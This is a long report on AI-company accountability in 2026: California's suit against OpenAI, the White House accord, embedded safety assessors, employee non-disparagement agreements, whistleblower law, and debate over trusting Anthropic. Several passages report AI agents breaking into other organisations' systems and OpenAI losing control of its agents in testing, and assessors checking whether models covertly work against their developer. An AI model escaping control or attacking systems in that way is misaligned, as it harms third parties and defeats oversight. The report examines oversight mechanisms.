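On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. These claims rest on old, general laws that offer stronger remedies than SB 53's fines. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

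The suit also concerns disclosure. Bonta's office claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes OpenAI's response to Bonta's subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, notified the organisations affected and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. It also complained that he had singled it out over a problem every major developer has found.

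No court has tested these allegations, and Bonta is an elected official arguing his own case. But his office had unusually good access, because the 2025 memorandum entitled it to meet senior OpenAI staff every quarter. If he still needed a subpoena, and then a lawsuit, to learn what had happened, meetings are a poor substitute for a clear duty to hand over records.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it morally binding.

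The board committee is the only part of the accord that concerns a company's structure, and it will add more at some companies than at others. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, the members of any new committee would depend on Elon Musk for their seats. The external auditor could matter more if it may publish its findings and the company cannot quietly replace it. Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. The accord would give the government no legal remedy if a company ignored its auditor's objections.

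OpenAI has said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI's first assessors are mainly studying how its models behave, whereas an auditor checks whether a company's controls exist and work as described.

### Embedded assessors

Outside testers usually get limited access to a model shortly before release. OpenAI has arranged such tests since GPT-4. These tests can reveal dangerous capabilities, but not whether staff ignored a warning or whether the company properly monitors its own AI agents. An embedded assessor, by contrast, works inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff.

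For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR staff and another researcher spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Assessors who stay for months could read more of the evidence themselves.

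In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access like an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Later that month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that embedded evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate concerns. A day later, OpenAI published its own principles, which include giving a company time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

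#### OpenAI's first four agreements

On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire builds tools for examining what happens inside a model. METR and Transluce are nonprofits that evaluate AI systems.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | It generally cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it |
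| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The access is deeper than outside testers normally get. Apollo's six researchers will spend four months at OpenAI and can examine training data, unfinished versions of models and records of flagged behaviour. But the access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group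 Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees.

OpenAI approves which of its employees Apollo's assessors may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If any other employee contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that managers switched off a monitor. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

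Some control of this kind is reasonable, since a single remark may be mistaken and assessors will see material that competitors and hostile governments would like to steal. OpenAI also notes that the industry has no standards for such work yet and says it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. But an employee with a serious concern is unlikely to raise it if the assessor must involve the employer first.

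Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but its public report can discuss only models that OpenAI has released. This restriction is harder to defend, because the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved models that OpenAI was still testing. Delaying publication until the model's release, or removing technical details, would have protected most of the same secrets.

#### Who pays, and who chooses?

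Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for all four engagements, including cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts.

Goodfire is the least independent. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. That work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an outside check.

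The prospect of future access can also influence an assessor that takes no fee. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. An assessor that hopes for better terms next year has a reason to be tactful now. Anthropic's embedded evaluators would be more independent if the company's trustees had to approve them, as the trustees already approve reviewers when they request an outside review of a Risk Report.

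#### When the assessor disagrees

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may then say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo has similar terms, and OpenAI cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. These protections are valuable because readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

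Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what assessors examine. The criticism of the word "independent" is fair, but the article passes over the most useful part of Transluce's agreement. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, including those on internal models.

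An outside report gives the SSC a source of information besides OpenAI's own staff. Committee members Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter have the technical background to use it. Informing the committee could matter more than the public report, although outsiders would see little of the effect unless the committee acted openly.

None of the four assessors can stop a release, and an unresolved finding does not necessarily delay one. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the model's safeguards on cyberattacks in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and released the model, although the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The model may well have been safe, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance.

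A company could address this by promising to refer the release decision to the SSC or an equivalent body before the model comes out if an assessor formally objects or cannot verify an important safeguard. Assessors would not have a veto, because that body could still approve the release, but it would then have to publish its reasons.

According to thezvi, the first four assignments also don't cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor with that task would ask whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the evidence in time, what it recommended and who, if anyone, overruled it.

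## What can employees find out and say?

Employees of frontier developers know much more than outsiders, but mostly about their own projects. Since mid-2024, former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic have been fairly free to criticise the companies. They still owe a duty of confidentiality, so they can say that a company is reckless but usually can't publish the evidence. American law gives much more protection to people who warn an official than to people who warn the public.

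### What staff can see

Little is public about how much staff know. The evidence consists of a few company policies, some press reports and the accounts of people who left, often on bad terms.

Employees of a developer do not always hear about its major decisions. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had launched, according to a press account quoted by the programmer Willison (2023). This was probably due to informality rather than secrecy, since nobody expected the product to matter much. Some staff who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

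Later restrictions were deliberate. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to restrict access to sensitive projects, and that staff developing its o1 model had to check that colleagues were on the project before discussing it in shared office areas. Developers have good security reasons for this, but safety researchers outside a project can't object to plans they don't know about.

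Anthropic also gives staff different levels of clearance. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to give ordinary staff summaries of the reports behind its main safety decisions, and a smaller group a less redacted version. It has since replaced those documents with Risk Reports, which it publishes with some redactions. Publication also lets employees spot errors that outsiders would miss. For example, if Anthropic claims in a Risk Report that it monitors all its AI agents, an engineer whose own team's agents are exempt from monitoring will be able to tell that the claim is wrong.

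Staff can also question executives. Anthropic employees have told outsiders that Dario Amodei answers difficult questions in meetings and on the company's internal chat. These answers have some value, but employees can seldom check what they are told about the board's discussions or the trustees' advice.

Direct contact with directors seems to be rarer, and some people have thought it dangerous. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director, feared a leak when he sent OpenAI's outside directors his memo about Sam Altman. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said the company had earlier given him a warning for sending directors a memo about its weak security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but an employee who has heard of it may hesitate before writing to a director.

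### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, over time. Until May 2024 it asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, according to the original Vox report, which Willison quotes. For many people that equity was worth millions of dollars.

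OpenAI's exit papers gave employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their shares, but in practice some had only a week. When at least two people asked for more time, OpenAI resisted and told one of them that not signing "could impact your equity", according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). After another former employee hired a lawyer, the company told him instead that he might keep his shares but could not take part in future sales that OpenAI organised. This threat was nearly as strong as the first, because such sales are often the only way to turn a private company's shares into cash.

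The secrecy clause helped the practice last for about five years, because only someone who had refused to sign could safely describe it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 without signing and said so online. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Vox published the terms on 17 May.

Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published documents that made it harder to believe he had not known. The incorporation papers of the company that handled employees' equity gave OpenAI wide power to cancel shares or block their sale, and Altman had signed them in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, whose signature was on exit documents, told staff that the wording dated from 2019 and that his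 team had noticed it about a month earlier.

A busy chief executive can sign a long legal document without reading it, so the signature does not prove that Altman knew. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit practices and his part in them (Fortune, 2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, though exaggerating in a court declaration is riskier than exaggerating on social media.

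On 23 May OpenAI withdrew most of the restrictions. According to NBC Los Angeles, which carried a CNBC report on the company's memo, OpenAI promised to:

- leave vested equity alone, whether or not its owner had signed
- take non-disparagement clauses out of its standard exit papers
- release former employees from existing clauses, unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released most of its past employees. The exception for people with mutual non-disparagement promises may matter more than its size suggests, because senior people are the most likely to have negotiated one and to know how the company made its decisions. The memo also did not settle who could sell shares. CNBC reported a month later that OpenAI would treat current and former employees alike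 in future sales.

In July a group of whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with workers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relayed a Washington Post report. They said the agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and had required them to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. This was legally more serious than a ban on public criticism, because an SEC rule bars companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency.

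### Anthropic's agreements and a disputed apology

Anthropic used similar clauses in some severance agreements, which offer departing employees benefits in exchange for promises. In July 2024, about two months after the OpenAI affair, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that he knew of such agreements. Anthropic first addressed the matter publicly that month.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that routinely using these clauses, even in narrow cases, conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing them. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". He also said the company would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

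Former staff dispute the word "unclear". Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, said that his agreement very explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms, though Anthropic had since released him. Habryka called McCandlish's statement a straightforward lie. McCandlish may have seen different agreements, or known less about them than he implied. But an employee would not find a written ban on mentioning a clause ambiguous, and McCandlish's apology would have been more convincing if he had admitted that such a ban is clear.

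OpenAI's practice was worse in one respect, because it threatened to take away something employees had already earned. There is no sign that Anthropic did the same. But both companies hid their clauses and changed course only around the time someone exposed them.

From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to impose any non-disparagement obligation that could discourage staff, applicants or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. It also allowed people to disclose any non-disparagement clause they had signed. The policy still permits some non-disparagement agreements. A former employee could publicly call a model dangerous, but might have less protection if she called an executive dishonest, unless she could connect the dishonesty to safety.

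### What the companies' policies promise now

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other large AI company. Transformer questioned how much of it was public relations, given the row that preceded it. The current *Raising Concerns Policy* covers AI safety as well as ordinary misconduct, with separate passages on retaliation, confidentiality and reports to outside bodies. Staff have also had an anonymous reporting line since April 2024.

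The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that campaigns for better protection and supports individual whistleblowers, reviewed the first version of OpenAI's policy and sent the company its criticisms. In January 2026, AIWI judged the expanded policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies, though most of the others had not published one (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026).

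Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower document, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes. The document explains how staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and forbids retaliation. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an anonymous channel for these reports, an emergency channel for harmful uses of its services, and a general forum for safety suggestions.

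What employees can report through Anthropic's anonymous channel depends on what the Responsible Scaling Policy requires. Before February 2026, an employee could have used it to report that Anthropic was training a model without adequate safeguards. The company has since dropped its pledge to pause in that situation, so the same conduct might no longer break the policy. This makes the channel less useful, although the whistleblowing document itself has not changed.

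In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025) found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published their whistleblowing policies. Google had still not published a full one a year later. The Information reported that one company, which AIWI did not name, answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, some developers said they protect people who report a concern in good faith, even if it turns out to be mistaken. Employees need to know that before they decide whether to speak, but they cannot learn it from a private survey answer.

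AIWI also claims to have evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy. AIWI has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since people hired to train models may not read compliance documents closely.

### What the law protects

In June 2024, weeks after the OpenAI affair, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They wanted staff to be able to raise concerns inside the company and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024).

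The letter asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover criticism over risk, create an anonymous route for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and support open criticism. It also asked them not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

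The request about confidential information is the hardest for a company to grant, because one employee's mistake could expose real secrets. But a company that refuses it can ignore an employee's warning and also stop the public from hearing that warning.

#### California

California's SB 53 gave some employees stronger rights from January 2026. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the law protects reports of violations of its own requirements and of specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, and employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem.

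These rights belong only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a safety evaluator, but probably not a designer who happens to hear about a danger. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on its response to a report, and tell its directors about reports at least once a quarter. Directors should therefore hear of serious complaints even if no executive wants to pass them on.

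#### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report a breach inside the company or to an authority. Unlike SB 53, it can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if an authority has failed to act in time or if the public faces imminent danger. The directive works through the national laws of member states, so it will mostly help staff in European offices. The AI Act's Code of Practice lists reminding workers of the company's whistleblower policy every year as one example of a healthy risk culture.

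#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and a companion bill followed in the House of Representatives. The Act would ban retaliation against people who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would cover staff in every state and every kind of job. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027.

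### If a release breaks the framework but no law

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI finds out that the company released a model before the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed it. She works on products, not safety. She believes OpenAI broke its safety framework but no law.

The engineer may well be wrong that skipping the review broke the law. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, but OpenAI has two frameworks, and it published the newer one specifically to meet its obligations in California and Europe. If only the older *Preparedness Framework* requires the review, OpenAI could argue that skipping it broke no statute. The engineer would still be protected as long as her belief is reasonable.

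The larger problem is that her job does not involve assessing or managing safety risks, so SB 53's special protection probably does not cover her. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation.

| Whom she tells | What protects her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager or OpenAI's anonymous line | OpenAI's policy, and the state's general law if she reasonably suspects a legal breach | OpenAI investigates itself |
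| The SSC | OpenAI's policy, probably; the general law less clearly, because the committee belongs to the Foundation, not her employer | She may have to reveal who she is |
| California's attorney general | The general law, if she reasonably suspects a legal breach | A breach of company policy alone is not enough |
| The SEC | Federal law, if she reasonably believes that OpenAI misled investors | The SEC protects investors, not the public's safety |
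| An embedded assessor | No specific law | The assessor must usually involve OpenAI first |
| A journalist | Almost nothing | OpenAI could dismiss her and sue for breach of confidentiality |

Her best choice is probably to get a lawyer's advice and then report to the attorney general, whose office is already suing OpenAI and who would want to know. She could also use the internal line, but if only five people knew the review had not happened, reporting anonymously would not hide her identity for long.

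If the missing review also broke the AI Act, a colleague in OpenAI's Dublin office might have more options, including going to the press if the authorities did nothing. At Anthropic, the same engineer could use the anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A complaint about the responsible scaling officer could go to a board member. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so its staff also have the federal protections for employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. Those protections might help if the company had told investors that it always followed its policy.

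The engineer's case is easy in one way, because either the group reviewed the model or it did not. People would more often disagree about whether the safeguards were good enough. Competent people can differ about that without anyone breaking a rule, and then she would have little to report except her own judgement. The federal bill could help her if she thought the danger was substantial and specific.

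### Who has spoken in the open

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, in the same week that Vox revealed the exit agreements. He and Sutskever had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had said it would give this work 20% of its computing power over four years. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and he joined Anthropic later that month.

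Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years working on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his claim that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood this but felt they had to win the race. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should make such decisions alone.

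Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that a race would eventually make it cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He did not accuse the company of breaking a rule. He had spent only four months there, so he may have had little chance to see it compromise on safety.

Two Anthropic employees who stayed supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. There is no public sign that Anthropic punished either of them.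 That suggests its staff can publicly disagree with the company about the size of the danger, but it does not show that they could reveal an internal dispute over a particular release.

The largest public action came in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Nolan, the signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The *Right to Warn* letter had thirteen signatures two years earlier.

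The two letters asked for different things, which probably explains part of the difference in numbers. The 2024 signatories criticised how their employers treated staff, while those in 2026 asked for something the whole industry would have to do together, which is much easier to say to one's own manager. Two months later, Amodei published an essay with almost the same title, and Altman agreed with its main point. Staff have also acted together to support a chief executive, as most of OpenAI's employees did in November 2023.

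Nolan attributes the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to this rising concern. The companies were also dealing with AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed to the pauses.

### How shares and secrecy affect who speaks

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic shares vest only after an employee has been there for six months. He left two months before that and so gave up all of his. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so his criticism of OpenAI could cost him money, while his criticism of Anthropic could in principle help a company he partly owns. A few shares are very unlikely to have been his motive, but most people in the industry have some financial interest.

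Equity can discourage criticism even when no contract forbids it. An employee whose shares vest over several years loses any that haven't vested if the company dismisses her, and a former employee whose savings are in the company's stock may not want to damage its reputation. Anthropic's listing weakens one form of pressure, because former staff can sell their shares on the market without the company's help once any restrictions on selling after the listing expire. OpenAI's former staff still depend largely on sales that the company arranges.

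Confidentiality affects what people say more than whether they speak. A former researcher can say that a company is moving too fast, but she can't describe a test result, name an unreleased model or quote the manager who dismissed her concern. Critics therefore tend to speak in general terms, and the company can reply that they have offered no evidence. Coxon's warning was about the direction of the whole industry, which he could discuss without revealing anything secret. Someone who had watched executives ignore a warning about a particular model would have more useful information but be much less free to share it.

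The decision records that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose could help. People whose pay and promotion do not depend on a decision going ahead would record their objections before the company acts. Since the public summary would leave out the objectors' names, a junior researcher could record a specific warning without resigning or breaking her contract. The records would not help people who do not hear about a decision in time, so the company would also have to tell more of its staff what it was planning.

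## How should employees and applicants judge a company whose decisions they cannot see?

People who apply to a frontier developer must decide whether to trust it before they see how it makes decisions, and many employees see little more. The best guide is conduct that outsiders can check, especially whether the company has kept promises that it would have benefited from breaking. A manager's assurances are much weaker evidence, because managers at a badly run company would offer the same ones. The silence of former employees is reassuring only if they were free to speak.

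### The case against trusting Anthropic

The most detailed public dispute about whether to trust a frontier developer concerns Anthropic. In November 2025 a critic posted a long case against its leadership on two forums that many AI safety researchers read. The critic thought other frontier developers were worse, but argued that Anthropic had attracted staff and money by promising to be different, then dropped its promises when they became inconvenient. They urged employees to press for stronger governance or consider stopping work on more capable models.

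One charge is that Anthropic broke a promise not to push the frontier, meaning not to release models more capable than its competitors'. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from a conversation with Dario Amodei believing that the company had made this commitment. A critic reported that Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former executive of the crypto exchange FTX, had the same impression. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed its peers on most common tests. Some employees later said that holding back had been the company's strategy for a time but never a commitment.

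The critic also accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Later versions omitted this promise, and the changelog did not mention the removal. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by employees who already had access to systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

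A third group of charges concerns lobbying over SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked legislators to let the attorney general sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and it opposed a new state agency with power to set and enforce safety rules. By the critic's count, legislators granted five of its nine requests in full and three in part, yet Anthropic never formally supported the bill. The critic claimed the company had also tried to defeat the bill and had behaved better than its competitors only because its staff objected. An Anthropic employee called both claims false and said the company had wanted a weaker bill with a better chance of becoming law.

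Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, later wrote that fines under New York's RAISE Act posed a real risk to smaller companies. At the time, the bill covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, which very few small companies could afford. The critic called Clark's statement a lie. It looks wrong, but no public evidence shows whether he knew that.

#### Documents and recollections

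An outsider can check some of these charges much better than others. The table includes two more, one about the Trust and one about exit agreements.

| Charge | What anyone can check | What depends on private accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic broke a promise not to push the frontier | Its early public statements and the Claude 3 Opus announcement | Whether Amodei made a promise |
| It quietly weakened its safety policy | Each version of the policy and its changelog | Whether leaders ignore the policy in practice |
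| It fought safety laws | Its letters on SB 1047 and Clark's statement | What it told officials in private, and why |
| Its Trust and board are weak | The 2026 prospectus | How trustees and directors behave |
| It silenced departing staff | A co-founder's admission and a former employee's signed account | Whether it refused a request to drop the clause |

The charge about the safety policy is the strongest, because anyone can compare two versions of the policy. The charge about the frontier is the weakest, because Amodei may have described a plan that people took for a commitment. Several people remembered their conversations with him similarly, so they probably did not invent the promise. The critic kept many sources anonymous to protect them, which is a fair reason, and said that some had shown supporting documents, but readers still can't judge those sources for themselves.

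Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character, had considered several of these complaints earlier the same month in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He accepted that investors may have believed there was a commitment, and thought that breaking one would count against the company. But he pointed out that Anthropic had taken costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier, and he thought that benefiting from a sincere reluctance that later gave way was different from breaking a promise.

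### The replies to the critic

Some readers replied that leaders sometimes have to change their minds, especially in a fast-changing field. The critic answered that Anthropic's leaders always changed their minds in the same direction, towards behaving like an ordinary company in a race, whereas leaders who were honestly learning would sometimes have become more cautious. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because competition grew fiercer throughout the period and could have pushed honest leaders the same way each time. However, a change of mind does not explain why a company would leave a dropped commitment out of its changelog.

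Another objection was that "untrustworthy" is too coarse, because it leaves unclear whether Anthropic is being compared with OpenAI, companies in general or an ideal developer, and what people should not trust it to do. The company might be reliable about publishing test results but unreliable about keeping promises that would make it lose its lead. This objection is useful to applicants, who need to know which promises matter to the job they want, though it does not refute any particular charge.

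The critic's opponents also pointed out that Anthropic employs many people who left OpenAI over its conduct. These people would probably notice a coordinated deception and would be hard to silence. This is a strong argument against a conspiracy but a weaker one against ordinary self-deception, in which well-meaning leaders report events selectively or persuade themselves that what helps the company also helps its mission. Staff who mostly see their own projects could miss that for years. One participant who thought Anthropic had probably been right to push the frontier still believed that many of its employees too readily believed what their leaders told them.

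Part of the disagreement was about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can see Anthropic's compromises as a normal part of staying competitive, while someone who thinks it likely may find them unforgivable. The charges of dishonesty don't depend on this, because the level of risk doesn't affect whether a statement is misleading.

Events in 2026 supported the critic on some points. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which fits the critic's warning that the company would give up a promise rather than fall behind. Its prospectus then showed that the Trust was weaker than its public description suggested. But Anthropic announced the February change openly and gave reasons. In September, Amodei also called for the whole industry to slow down, which the critic had complained Anthropic would not do.

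### Should people who worry about AI work for these companies?

#### The case for joining

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he says a company at the frontier can reduce risk in ways that others cannot. He thinks it can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, attract staff by acting responsibly, which forces competitors to improve, and tell the world what the most capable models can do.

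Many people consider it unethical to join a race that everyone would be better off without. Karnofsky does not think this describes Anthropic's situation, because too many of its competitors do not believe in the risks, or do not care about them, and would race whatever Anthropic did. He expects that if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, progress would slow only slightly and the remaining companies would be less careful.

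Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he is not disinterested, but his argument may still be right. It depends on a claim about how competitors would react if a leading developer withdrew, which is hard to test because none has.

Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion with more doubt. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks a person can do good inside a company that is harmful overall. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more, and believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also says no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He joined anyway because he thought helping to design Claude's character might be the most useful work he could do.

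#### The case against

Some critics think one more safety researcher makes very little difference. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no developer has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than people and that a new recruit would not substantially improve the odds. The recruit's contract might also forbid sharing any important safety discovery the company made.

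People who join also lend the company their reputation. Carlsmith worried that joining Anthropic would make others trust it more than they should, and he published his disagreements with the company partly for that reason. He accepted that he was adding to a concentration of safety researchers at one company, which could make them think alike and discourage them from criticising it. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argued that ethically motivated people who might have accepted low academic salaries had instead gone to the companies, leaving universities with fewer independent critics and advisers to offer governments.

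#### It depends on the job

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) answers that "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety research, governance and information security, but advises readers to avoid most others, including sales, fundraising and research that makes models more capable, unless they trust the company's leaders and structure enough to want the whole company to succeed. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway. A company usually hires the person it expects to do the job best, so the next candidate would probably do less harm.

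80,000 Hours is connected to one side of this debate because Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder. 80,000 Hours last substantially revised its advice in August 2024, so its comments on particular companies are old. It drew on three surveys of people it considered experts, but none of them covered how employees or applicants rate the companies, so they don't show what staff think of their own leaders.

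Some evidence suggests that insiders can change what a company does. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns publicly and privately about the company's political activities, and obtained clarifications and commitments. But winning a commitment about politics is probably easier than stopping a profitable release.

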